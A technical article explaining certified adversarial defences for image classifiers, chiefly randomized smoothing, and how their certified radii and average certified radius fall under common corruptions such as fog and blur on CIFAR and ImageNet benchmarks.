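# Certified Adversarial Defences Under Common Corruptions and Distribution Shift

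## Certified defences and common corruptions

A certified defence classifies inputs, nearly always images, and provides a proof with each prediction that no change to that input below a stated size can alter the answer. Common corruptions are ordinary, non-malicious forms of image degradation, such as fog, motion blur, sensor noise, low contrast or heavy compression.

Researchers long studied certified defences and common corruptions separately. Papers on certified defences tested their proofs on images much like the training images, while papers on corruptions measured accuracy without proving robustness. In *A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing under Common Corruptions*, Sun, Mehra and colleagues computed certificates for corrupted images and found that the certified radii fell sharply under weather-like corruptions. They had circulated a first version in 2021 as *Certified Adversarial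 Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*. Researchers disagree about what such results imply. Some conclude that the guarantees fail in practice, some find that certified robustness carries over to unfamiliar data, and some hold that a proof should cover the shift in the data itself.

### Why researchers wanted proofs

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adversarial example as an image that is close to an original under some measure of distance and that the classifier gets wrong. Making one uses gradients, as training does. Training adjusts the network's weights, using the gradient of its error with respect to them, to reduce that error. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the pixels to increase the error, while keeping the image within a fixed distance of the original.

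On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour pictures in ten classes, an adversary may usually change each pixel value by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 brightness levels out of 256. This is a limit on the $\ell_\infty$ distance, the largest change to any single value. Most work on certificates under corruption instead uses the $\ell_2$ distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

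Early defences tended to fail soon after publication. Athalye and colleagues examined nine uncertified defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2018 and found that seven relied on what they named obfuscated gradients. Such a defence spoils the gradient an attacker would follow to find adversarial examples, but the examples still exist. One kind first cleans the image with a step that has no usable derivative. Since cleaning changes an image little, Athalye and colleagues ran the step as usual but computed gradients as if it did nothing, which made the attack work again. With this and related methods, they broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially.

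Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then broke thirteen newer defences, all from leading conferences. The designers had already tried adaptive attacks, meaning attacks built against the specific defence, but had missed the ones that worked. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes the field as a persistent cycle of defences being proposed and then broken.

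Adversarial training is the main defence that has held up under attack. It trains the network on adversarial examples generated during training. In tests by Athalye and colleagues, a network trained this way kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks with a perturbation limit of 0.031. This figure measures empirical robustness, which is accuracy against the particular attacks tried, so a better attack may lower it. Only a proof can rule out every attack within the limit.

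### Randomized smoothing

By 2019, several methods could prove a network's robustness, but none had scaled to ImageNet (1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes) because they required analysing the network's internals. Randomized smoothing avoids this by treating the network as a black box. Two earlier groups had proved guarantees for it that were looser than necessary. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the tight guarantee that later work uses.

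Start with any classifier $f$, the base classifier. Given an image $x$, make many copies, add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value of every copy, and let $f$ label each one. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the label that $f$ gives most often:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

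Write $p_A$ for the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label and $p_B$ for the probability of the runner-up. The theorem states that $g$ returns the same label for $x+\delta$ as for $x$, whatever the direction of $\delta$, as long as the $\ell_2$ length of $\delta$ is below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

This $R$ is the certified radius. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. It maps 0.5 to 0, 0.84 to about 1, and 0.977 to about 2, and its output grows without limit as the probability approaches 1.

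The reasoning behind the theorem is geometrical. The noisy copies form a cloud around $x$, and moving the image by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud by $\delta$. If the move is short compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote cannot change much. To find out how much it could change at worst, Cohen and colleagues looked, in the two-class case, for the most fragile base classifier that still gives the winning class a share $p_A$ around $x$. It turns out to be one with a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. For that classifier the winning share after the move is

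$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half exactly when $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Nothing in the argument depends on what $f$ is or how anyone trained it. The bound is also tight: for any longer perturbation, some base classifier with the same vote shares would change its answer. A larger radius therefore requires either better vote shares, more noise, or knowledge about $f$ beyond the votes.

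Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Label 100 noisy copies and take the most frequent label as the candidate.
2. Label 100,000 fresh copies and count how often the candidate appears. Reusing the first batch would bias the estimate, since that batch picked the candidate.
3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound on $p_A$ that is too high with probability at most $\alpha = 0.001$.
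4. Assume the worst about the runner-up, namely that it takes all remaining votes, so that $p_B = 1 - p_A$. If the bound on $p_A$ exceeds one half, return the label with its radius; otherwise abstain.

With $p_B$ set this way, the two terms of the formula are negatives of each other, and the radius simplifies to $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The certificate holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty, though reducing $\alpha$ to raise that confidence has little downside.

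The shortcut in the last step can make the certified radius smaller. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.25, 80% of copies get the right label, and the other 20% are spread across enough labels that no wrong label gets more than 5%. The full formula would give a radius of 0.31, and the simplified one gives 0.21.

### How the vote share sets the radius

The following radii come from the simplified formula at $\sigma = 0.25$, the noise level that Sun and colleagues use for their CIFAR experiments.

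| Lower bound on $p_A$ | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.06 |
| 0.80 | 0.21 |
| 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 0.58 |
| 0.999 | 0.77 |
| 0.99993 (all 100,000 copies agree) | 0.95 |

If a corruption lowers $p_A$ on an image from 0.99 to 0.80, the smoothed classifier still gives the correct label by a wide majority, but the certified radius falls from about 0.58 to about 0.21, a loss of almost two thirds. Accuracy on corrupted images is a poor guide to certified robustness on them mainly because a corruption can greatly shrink the certified radius without causing any misclassification.

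The last row of the table shows the largest radius that can be certified. If all $n$ copies agree, the best available lower bound on $p_A$ is $\alpha^{1/n}$, which is 0.99993 for $n = 100{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.001$. No image can then get a radius above roughly $3.8\sigma$, or 0.95 at $\sigma = 0.25$, however robust the classifier is. Ten times as many samples would raise this limit only to about 1.09 at the same $\sigma$. Sampling is already slow. On an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for one ImageNet image.

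The ceiling rises in proportion to the noise, but more noise also makes the images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues had an ordinary accuracy of 67% at $\sigma = 0.25$, 57% at $\sigma = 0.5$ and 44% at $\sigma = 1$.

Cohen and colleagues point out that an $\ell_2$ perturbation of length 1 could change one pixel by 255 brightness levels, ten pixels by 80, or a thousand pixels by 8. The noise is far larger. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so noise at $\sigma = 0.25$ has a typical length of about 14. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* counts the small radii as a serious limitation, since an attacker can often leave the certified region without visibly changing the picture.

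### Training for certificates

The theorem holds for any base classifier, however inaccurate. The base classifier must recognise images under heavy noise to get large radii on correct predictions, and a network trained only on clean images generally does not. Most of the relevant progress since 2019 came from training better base classifiers without changing the certificate.

**Gaussian-augmented training** is the simplest remedy and the usual baseline. It adds Gaussian noise to the training images, at the same $\sigma$ used for certification, and keeps the labels. Cohen and colleagues used it to certify 49% of ImageNet test images at radius 0.5.

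**SmoothAdv**, introduced by Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, adapts adversarial training to smoothing. An ordinary attack searches for an image that fools the base classifier. SmoothAdv attacks the smoothed classifier instead, searching for a nearby image on which the network's output probabilities, averaged over several noisy copies, give the wrong answer. The network is then trained on noisy copies of that image. Averaging the error instead of the probabilities is a similar method, but it gave ineffective attacks when Cohen and colleagues tried it. At radius 0.5, SmoothAdv raised the certified share from 49% to 56% on ImageNet and from 43% to 58% on CIFAR-10. The training is a heuristic and provides no guarantee, so certification still relies on the same sampling procedure as before.

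**MACER**, from Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, needs no attacks. It adds the certified radius to the training objective. Besides the usual classification loss, a correctly classified image incurs a penalty

$$\lambda \cdot \max\{\epsilon + \tilde{\epsilon} - CR,\; 0\},$$

where $CR$ is its certified radius, $\epsilon$ the target, $\tilde{\epsilon}$ a safety margin and $\lambda$ a weight. The penalty vanishes once the radius clears the target with the margin to spare. Counted votes have no useful gradient, so Zhai and colleagues compute the radius during training from the network's output probabilities. On ImageNet, MACER took 39% less training time than adversarial training and still did better.

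**Interval bound propagation** (IBP), unlike smoothing, uses no random noise. It replaces each pixel value with an interval containing every value the attacker could choose, then computes an interval for every quantity in the network, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is higher than the highest possible score of every other class, the prediction is certain to be safe. The intervals widen with each layer, and Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that the method needs a special training loss to keep them tight and becomes infeasible on complex networks or high-dimensional data. When Sun and colleagues tried an improved relative of IBP on the 110-layer network they used for smoothing on CIFAR-10, the certified radii were close to zero, so they had to test it on an 18-layer network instead.

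### Certified accuracy and average certified radius

Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least $r$. It gives a curve, one value for each $r$, that falls as $r$ grows. For a single number, researchers use the average certified radius (ACR), which counts a wrong prediction as a radius of zero:

$$\text{ACR} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} CR(x)\cdot \mathbf{1}[g(x)=y].$$

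Here $D$ is the test set, and the last factor is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise. The ACR equals the area under the certified-accuracy curve because each correctly classified image adds a strip as long as its certified radius.

A toy case shows how the measures come apart. Let a test set hold four images, two with radius 0.58, one with 0.21 and one misclassified. Accuracy is 75%, certified accuracy at radius 0.25 is 50%, and the ACR is 0.34. Now let fog reduce the first two radii to 0.21. Accuracy remains 75%, certified accuracy at 0.25 drops to zero, and the ACR drops to 0.16. (Averaging in this way has faults of its own, chiefly in how it weighs easy images against hard ones.)

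On clean CIFAR-10 images at $\sigma = 0.25$, Sun and colleagues measured an ACR of 0.461 for Gaussian-augmented training, 0.519 for SmoothAdv and 0.539 for MACER, against the ceiling of 0.95. For ImageNet they used $\sigma = 0.5$, where the ceiling is about 1.9, so ACRs from the two datasets do not belong on one scale. For a benchmark with $c$ types of corruption they compute the ACR under each and take the plain average, the mean ACR:

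$$\text{mACR} = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\text{ACR}_i.$$

### The corruption benchmarks

In 2019, Hendrycks and Dietterich created the standard test sets, CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, by applying 15 kinds of corruption to existing test images, each at five levels of severity. Corruptions such as fog don't change which object an image shows, so the original labels can be reused.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie followed in 2021 with the C-bar sets, whose ten corruptions look unlike the first fifteen. These sets guard against methods that have in effect learned the original list. The CIFAR versions use blue noise, brown noise, a checkerboard, circular patterns, lines, pinching, ripples, sparkles, inverse sparkles and a colour fringe like that from cheap lenses. The ImageNet version keeps five of these and replaces the other five.

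Certifying CIFAR-10-C alone would take 130 days on one graphics card at 15 seconds an image, because it contains 75 corrupted versions of a 10,000-image test set. Sun and colleagues therefore certified 500 images for each corruption and severity on the CIFAR sets, and 350 on ImageNet.

### Image frequency

Much of the argument over certificates and corruptions concerns the spatial frequency of a corruption, meaning how finely its pattern varies across the image. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of striped patterns. Low frequencies are slow changes of brightness across the whole picture, while high frequencies are fine stripes that alternate from one pixel to the next. On a 32-by-32 image, the scale runs from 0, a uniform shift in brightness, to 16. Natural photographs have most of their power at low frequencies and extremely little at high ones. Gaussian noise has the same power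 at every frequency, so relative to a photograph it is strongest at high frequencies.

Sun and colleagues sorted the 15 corruptions into groups whose spectra looked alike. For each corruption, they subtracted each clean image from its corrupted version, took the spectrum of the difference, and averaged over the images.

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Low frequency | brightness, contrast, fog, frost, snow |
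| Mid frequency | defocus blur, frosted-glass blur, motion blur, zoom blur, elastic distortion |
| High frequency | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise, pixelation, JPEG compression |

The sorting is by eye, and Sun and colleagues call it rough. Blurring wipes out fine detail, but it falls in the middle group, probably because photographs have so little power at the finest scales that most of what a blur removes is at coarser ones. Each group has five corruptions, so each contributes a third of the mACR on the C sets. The CIFAR-10 C-bar set has a different balance, with most of its ten corruptions in the low and middle ranges.

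## What a certificate still proves about a corrupted image

Sun and colleagues concluded from the shrinking radii that certified models are not ready for deployment, but their results do not suggest that the certificates were false. Corruption affects three properties of certification differently. Validity means that the prediction stays the same within the stated radius. Coverage is the share of corrupted images that get a radius large enough to be useful. Correctness means that the certified prediction is right. Fog does not affect validity, but it tends to reduce coverage. It can also make a certified prediction wrong, and this error cannot be detected from the certificate.

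### Validity needs no assumption about the data

The smoothing theorem needs only an input, a base classifier and the vote shares around that input. Cohen and colleagues prove it for every point in the input space, so it covers clean photographs, foggy ones and pure static. If the certification procedure gives a foggy image a radius of 0.3, no perturbation of that image shorter than 0.3 can change the answer.

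The 99.9% confidence also holds for corrupted images. The remaining 0.1% is the chance of an unlucky draw of Gaussian noise, which the defender generates afresh for every image, corrupted or not. Deterministic methods such as IBP don't have this source of error. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023), which defends research on certification, defines a sound certifier as one that never certifies falsely at any input, wherever the input came from.

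A corruption therefore affects the certificate only through the votes.

### The clean image's certificate does not cover the corrupted one

All of this concerns a certificate computed at the corrupted image. One computed at the clean original does not help, because ordinary corruptions can move an image much further than any certified radius.

Take a 32-by-32 colour image and brighten every value by 0.1 on the scale from 0 to 1, ignoring values that would exceed 1. A person would notice the change but would still recognise the picture easily. Its $\ell_2$ length is

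$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{3072 \times 0.1^2} = 0.1\sqrt{3072} \approx 5.5,$$

while the largest radius available at $\sigma = 0.25$ is about 0.95. Even if all the noisy copies of the clean image agree, the worst-case formula for the winning share after the move gives $\Phi(3.8 - 22)$, which is zero for all practical purposes. More noise is no way out. The ceiling of $3.8\sigma$ reaches 5.5 only at $\sigma \approx 1.45$, where the standard deviation of the noise exceeds the entire brightness range. On ImageNet, an image has 150,528 values at the usual resolution of 224 by 224, so the same brightening has a length of about 39, against a ceiling of 1.9 at $\sigma = 0.5$.

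A radius of 0.95 covers a uniform shift of at most 0.017 per value, or about four brightness levels out of 256. An 80% vote gives a radius of 0.21, which is too small to cover a shift of one level, because that shift has a length of 0.22.

Brightening may still leave the prediction unchanged, because a certificate has to hold in the worst direction and a uniform shift may be harmless. Sun and colleagues found that the brightness corruption in CIFAR-10-C lowered the ACR of the Gaussian-trained classifier only from 0.461 to 0.439, but they had to compute new certificates at the brightened images to learn this.

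### What ACR on corrupted data measures

The ACR on a corrupted test set measures certified robustness to an attack on an already corrupted image. First the weather or the camera degrades the image $x$ into $\hat{x}$, in a way nobody chooses. Then an attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to $\hat{x}$. Sun and colleagues compute the certified radius around $\hat{x}$ rather than $x$.

When a vehicle's camera takes a picture in fog, an attacker may be able to tamper with the digital image before it reaches the classifier. The fog may already have moved the image by 5.5, and the attacker may move it by another 0.2. The worst-case guarantee applies only to the attacker's 0.2. Resisting an attacker who could also choose the fog would require a guarantee that covers the shift caused by the fog.

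A radius certified at a corrupted image can understate the protection against an attacker who alters the image before the corruption. Suppose that fog blends the image $x$ with a fixed grey layer $h$, so that $\hat{x} = (1-t)x + th$. A perturbation $\delta$ added before the fog then reaches the classifier as $(1-t)\delta$. In this simple model, a radius of $R$ at the foggy image covers earlier perturbations up to $R/(1-t)$, which is $2R$ for an even blend.

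The ACR also combines accuracy and radius size in one number, because wrong predictions count as zero. For the Gaussian-trained classifier on CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues report an ACR of 0.187 in fog. An accurate but weakly protected classifier, right on 90% of the images with a radius of 0.21, would score about that, and so would one that is wrong or abstains on 60% of the images and has a radius of 0.47 on the rest.

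A very small ACR is less ambiguous. If a share $s$ of the images has a correct label and a radius of at least $r$, the ACR is at least $s \cdot r$. The Gaussian-trained classifier on ImageNet had an ACR of 0.013 in fog, so fewer than 3% of the foggy test images can have had both a correct label and a radius of at least 0.5. The theorem still applied to each certificate, but the classifier had almost no useful coverage.

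### A certified prediction can be wrong

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, point out that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input that the model labels differently. Papers often present this as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The two are the same only if the model's current label is correct, which researchers can check on a labelled test set but not in deployment.

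If the smoothed classifier labels a lorry in fog as a ship, with a radius of 0.3, the certificate is still valid. It guarantees that no change to the foggy image with a norm below 0.3 will restore the label "lorry". A larger radius would only mean that the wrong label persists under larger changes.

Cullen and colleagues illustrate the point with a classifier that ignores its input and gives the same class with probability 0.75 everywhere. At $\sigma = 0.25$, it would get a certified radius of about 0.17 on every image, but on a test set with ten equally common classes it would be right only 10% of the time. A less extreme version could arise under corruption if the base classifier gave the same label to every heavily fogged image. Its votes on those images would be consistent, so their certified radii would be large even though it could no longer recognise them.

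Wrong labels with large certified radii occur in practice. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) produced misclassified CIFAR-10 images with a mean certified radius of 0.35 at $\sigma = 0.25$, compared with 0.30 for natural images. On ImageNet at the higher noise levels, however, the misclassified images had smaller radii than the natural ones.

A radius may sometimes be evidence that a label is correct. Cullen and colleagues allow that adversarial examples may tend to get smaller certificates because they lie close to decision boundaries, but they regard this as a heuristic with no theory behind it. Mangal and colleagues cite work on vision-based control systems in which networks trained for robustness tended to be more accurate at the inputs where they were robust. Users would have to test how far they can rely on such a correlation, and one measured in clear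 weather may not hold in fog.

### What an operator without labels sees

For each image, the operator of a deployed system gets either a label with a radius or an abstention. The operator cannot compute certified accuracy or the ACR, since both require the true labels.

Suppose two systems are each given 100 foggy images, and an operator accepts any prediction with a certified radius of at least 0.25. At that radius, the first system certifies 30 correct labels and abstains on the other 70 images. The second certifies 30 correct labels and 70 wrong ones. Both have a certified accuracy of 30%, but the operator can see a problem only with the first system, because it abstains so often.

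The operator could track the average radius over time without labelled data. A sudden drop would mean that the votes had become less consistent, perhaps because of fog, but a steady average would not mean that the predictions were still correct. Cullen and colleagues go further and argue that the only reliable and actionable information a certification technique currently provides is the absence of a certificate.

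With randomized smoothing, the operator may not have a radius. Because certification is slow, Cohen and colleagues also provide a faster prediction procedure that returns a label or an abstention, but no radius. With 100 noisy copies of each image, it took 0.15 seconds per image and abstained on 12% of ordinary ImageNet test images, a rate that fell to 1% with 10,000 copies. The procedure also limits the risk of returning a label that differs from the smoothed classifier's own choice, but that choice may itself be wrong. An operator who uses this procedure has no certificate for the image at hand and has to rely on the certified accuracy that the developers published.

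### Published certified accuracy assumes familiar data

Unlike an individual certificate, that published figure does depend on where the images come from. Mangal and colleagues make the dependence explicit. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution of unattacked images, and let an attacker perturb each of them by at most $\epsilon$. They prove that

$$\text{certified accuracy on } \mathcal{D} \text{ at radius } \epsilon \;\leq\; \text{accuracy under attack},$$

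whatever strategy the attacker uses. The reason is simple. If the classifier labels an image correctly and has a certificate of size $\epsilon$ there, the attacker cannot change that label, so all such images remain correct. The proof assumes that images from different classes lie at least $2\epsilon$ apart and that a perturbation within $\epsilon$ never changes the true class.

Researchers estimate certified accuracy over $\mathcal{D}$ from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 500 ImageNet test images to estimate 49% at radius 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, puts the true value within about 6 percentage points of that estimate with 95% confidence. This uncertainty is separate from the 0.1% chance of error in each certificate. The bound holds only for random samples from $\mathcal{D}$. Foggy images come from a different distribution, so a larger sample of clear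 images would not help estimate certified accuracy on them.

The theorem covers distribution shifts that move every image by no more than $\epsilon$. Brightening by 0.1 moves images much further than that. One can instead let $\mathcal{D}$ be a distribution of foggy images and certify a sample of those, which is in effect what Sun and colleagues did for each corruption in the benchmarks. The resulting bound applies only to that kind of fog at those severities, and an operator who doesn't know what conditions to expect can't draw the right sample. In very heavy fog the separation assumption may also fail, because all the images approach the same grey.

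### Does a certificate make the system secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security and may amount to security theatre, meaning measures that make people feel protected without protecting them much. They worry that users who hear the word "guarantee" will neglect other safeguards. They want researchers to present certificates as "constrained assurances tied to specific threat models, perturbation bounds, and data distributions".

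The data distribution limits what one can infer from a published accuracy figure, but a certificate computed for a particular image doesn't depend on any distribution. It is limited by the size and kind of perturbation it covers. Cullen and colleagues show that even switching from one measure of distance to another can weaken the protection. If all $d$ values in an image change at once, an $\ell_2$ radius of $R$ covers changes of only up to $R/\sqrt{d}$ each. For CIFAR-10 and the maximum radius of 0.95, that is the 0.017 from the brightness example, roughly half of the 0.031 that attackers are usually allowed in $\ell_\infty$ tests.

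The best defence of certification is that a certificate can serve as a filter. Mangal and colleagues describe a system that accepts a prediction only if it can certify it at a chosen size $\epsilon$, and otherwise rejects the input or passes it to a person. They prove that an attacker limited to $\epsilon$ cannot have changed an accepted prediction, because every image within $\epsilon$ of the received one gets the same label, including the unaltered original. The argument also holds in fog, provided that "original" means the foggy image before the attack.

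This guarantee is compatible with the claim by Cullen and colleagues that a certificate provides no information about whether someone has attacked the input. An attacker may have altered an accepted image within $\epsilon$ without affecting its label, or may have gone beyond $\epsilon$, changed the label and still obtained a certificate. Cullen and colleagues accept the guarantee for attackers known to stay within $\epsilon$. The disagreement is over how useful the guarantee is when a deployer cannot be sure that attackers will do so.

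Corruptions are less open to dispute, because fog clearly changes an image by more than the limit. The filter can rule out that a small attack changed the foggy image's label, but not that the fog did.

Mangal and colleagues would answer that robustness to small perturbations is a minimal requirement, and that nobody can formally define "looks the same to a person" so that it can be certified. A second neural network could judge how similar images are, but an attacker might fool that network too. This is a good reason to keep the small-perturbation guarantee, since a classifier that fails under imperceptible changes is unreliable under any conditions. However, the guarantee still covers only small perturbations. Cullen and colleagues concede that partial protection can improve security, but they expect complacency to undo much of the gain. They argue this mainly by analogy with privacy guarantees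 used as advertising, and they report no evidence from deployed certified systems.

The filter also becomes less useful as images get worse. With a threshold of 0.5, it would reject or wrongly accept more than 97% of the foggy ImageNet images in the tests by Sun and colleagues, and the ACR does not show how many would be rejected and how many wrongly accepted. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can provoke rejections on purpose to make a system less useful, and fog could have the same effect without an attacker. They also consider smoothing too slow for checking every input and recommend certifiers based on Lipschitz bounds, which are limits on how fast a network's output can change with its input. Developers can compute such a bound before deployment, and checking each image is then fast enough for real-time use.

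## The case that the guarantees fail on corrupted images

Sun and colleagues base their case on the size of the certified radii, since valid certificates are of little use if most of the radii are tiny. In their December 2021 preprint, they describe certified models as "not yet ready for deployment in the real world". In the 2022 version for ECCV, a computer-vision conference, they call the models unfit for such deployment. One of the seven authors, Dan Hendrycks, had co-created the standard corruption benchmarks.

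They point out that researchers had measured progress by the average certified radius (ACR) on clean test images, but a classifier in use will also meet corrupted images, where they found the ACR to be much lower. The drop appeared on every dataset they tried and with a different certification method, and better training did not reduce it. Other networks coped well with the same corrupted images, so they attribute the drop to the certified defences rather than to the difficulty of the images.

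### Test design

Sun and colleagues trained ResNet-110, a standard 110-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set of small images in 100 classes. They used the 50-layer version, ResNet-50, for ImageNet. They set $\sigma$ to 0.25 for the CIFAR sets and 0.5 for ImageNet, in both training and certification. They then certified the corrupted images with the unchanged procedure of Cohen and colleagues.

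The study concerned corruptions that a developer cannot foresee, so the baseline models were trained on only one of the fifteen corruptions, Gaussian noise. Two others, shot noise and impulse noise, are also random noise at the level of single pixels. Training therefore partly prepared these models for the high-frequency group, but not for the low-frequency group.

Even with samples of 500 images for each corruption and severity, certifying one model on CIFAR-10-C takes about six and a half days on one graphics card at the speed that Cohen and colleagues reported. ImageNet-C, at 350 images each, takes about 33 days. These running times probably explain why so few groups have run such tests.

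Image networks often begin with a layer that normalizes the input, but Sun and colleagues left it out because it lowered certified robustness under corruption. On ImageNet, leaving it out reduced ACR on clean images and raised it on corrupted ones. With the layer in place, the relative losses would probably have been larger than the published ones.

### Losses by dataset and frequency

The table gives the ACR of the Gaussian-trained baseline, with the change from clean images in brackets.

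| Test images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.461 | 0.238 | 0.600 |
| C set, all 15 corruptions | 0.363 (−21%) | 0.169 (−29%) | 0.256 (−57%) |
| Low-frequency group | 0.301 (−35%) | 0.131 (−45%) | 0.155 (−74%) |
| Mid-frequency group | 0.353 (−23%) | 0.167 (−30%) | 0.228 (−62%) |
| High-frequency group | 0.435 (−6%) | 0.208 (−13%) | 0.385 (−36%) |
| C-bar set, 10 corruptions | 0.314 (−32%) | 0.130 (−45%) | 0.266 (−56%) |

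Sun and colleagues published two figures that need correcting. They give 0.182 for the mid-frequency group on CIFAR-100, but their results for the five corruptions in that group average 0.167, which also fits the overall mean. They also report a loss of about 30% on both CIFAR datasets, which is right for CIFAR-100 but too high for CIFAR-10.

On all three datasets, high-frequency corruptions cause the smallest losses and low-frequency corruptions the largest, at 35% to 74%. The low-frequency losses vary widely because fog and low contrast account for most of them. All of these figures are averages over five levels of severity, so they include mild corruption. At the highest severity on CIFAR-10, the loss reached 54%.

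The C-bar results show that the problem is not limited to the original fifteen corruptions. The loss is larger on C-bar for both CIFAR sets and about the same for ImageNet. C-bar has a greater share of low- and mid-frequency corruptions. In a test that used neither benchmark, Sun and colleagues also found low radii when they perturbed CIFAR-10 images at one low frequency at a time.

ImageNet is the most worrying case because its photographs are closest to what a deployed system would see. Its high-frequency group loses 36%, as much as the low-frequency group on CIFAR-10. The maximum radius rises with the noise level $\sigma$, so dividing each ACR by $\sigma$ makes the datasets easier to compare. The ImageNet model has a higher ACR than the CIFAR-100 model on clean images ($1.2\sigma$ against $0.95\sigma$) but a lower one on corrupted images ($0.5\sigma$ against $0.7\sigma$).

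An ACR of 0.155 also means that at most 31% of the low-frequency ImageNet images were correctly labelled with a radius of 0.5 or more. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of clean images at that radius with the same kind of training. The true share under corruption is probably well below 31%, because it would reach that limit only if every image certified at 0.5 had a radius of exactly 0.5 and every other image added nothing to the average.

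ImageNet's much worse result is harder to explain. The ImageNet experiment differs from the CIFAR ones in image size, number of classes, network and noise level, and Sun and colleagues did not vary these one at a time. The 57% comes from one ImageNet model at one noise level, so it does not establish that certified robustness becomes more fragile as images get larger.

### Better training does not reduce the relative loss

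SmoothAdv and MACER were the leading methods for training smoothed classifiers when Sun and colleagues ran their tests, and they clearly beat the Gaussian baseline on clean images. If they made the classifier more robust in general, they might also lose less under corruption. The next table gives the ACR on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10-C. The group values for SmoothAdv and MACER are averages of the published results for single corruptions.

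| Defence | Clean | Corrupted | Low | Mid | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian-augmented training | 0.461 | 0.363 | 0.301 | 0.353 | 0.435 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.519 | 0.411 | 0.325 | 0.427 | 0.479 |
| MACER | 0.539 | 0.426 | 0.344 | 0.436 | 0.501 |

The baseline, MACER and SmoothAdv each lose about 21% of their clean ACR under corruption. MACER's ACR is 17% higher than the baseline's on both clean and corrupted images, and SmoothAdv's is 13% higher on both. The two methods therefore keep their relative advantage under corruption, but neither reduces the fraction of ACR lost.

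The defences rank the same on corrupted images as on clean ones, so someone choosing a defence can use the clean ranking. The results are less encouraging for anyone hoping that further progress on clean images will solve the problem. MACER's ACR on corrupted images (0.426) is lower than the simple baseline's on clean images (0.461), so the average corruption in the benchmark lowers ACR by more than MACER's training raised it.

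The overall 21% does not show how the groups differ. On low-frequency corruptions, MACER loses 36% and SmoothAdv 37%, slightly more than the baseline's 35%. They offset this on mid-frequency corruptions, where they lose 19% and 18% against the baseline's 23%. SmoothAdv's lead shrinks from 13% on clean images to 8% on low-frequency corruptions. Better training thus helped least on low-frequency corruptions, which caused the largest losses. However, differences of one or two percentage points may not mean much with samples of 500 images.

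### Interval bounds show the same pattern

Smoothing may do badly because it adds heavy noise to images that the corruption has already degraded. To show that their finding was more general, Sun and colleagues tested CROWN-IBP, a relative of IBP that adds no noise and that failed on their 110-layer network.

The table compares the method with smoothing (the Gaussian-trained baseline) on ResNet-18, an 18-layer network. It shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10-C at radius 0.25, in per cent.

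| Method and network | Clean | Corrupted | Low | Mid | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP, ResNet-18 | 39.1 | 32.0 | 24.9 | 34.2 | 37.0 |
| Smoothing, ResNet-18 | 65.0 | 52.4 | 42.8 | 52.9 | 61.6 |
| Smoothing, ResNet-110 | 65.4 | 53.4 | 44.6 | 53.7 | 61.9 |

CROWN-IBP certifies far fewer images than smoothing under every condition, but corruption reduces its certified accuracy by a similar proportion. It loses 18% of its clean certified accuracy overall and 36% on low-frequency corruptions, while smoothing on the same network loses 19% and 34%. CROWN-IBP uses no random noise at certification, so such noise cannot be the whole explanation for the losses.

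CROWN-IBP's low accuracy on clean images is less informative about the effect of corruption. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) explain in *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of deterministic certified defences, that methods of this family work best for limits on the largest change to any single pixel value. Under an $\ell_2$ limit, presumably the kind the radius of 0.25 refers to here, the set of possible images has a rounded shape that is hard to track through the layers. A fairer comparison might raise CROWN-IBP's accuracy without changing its relative loss.

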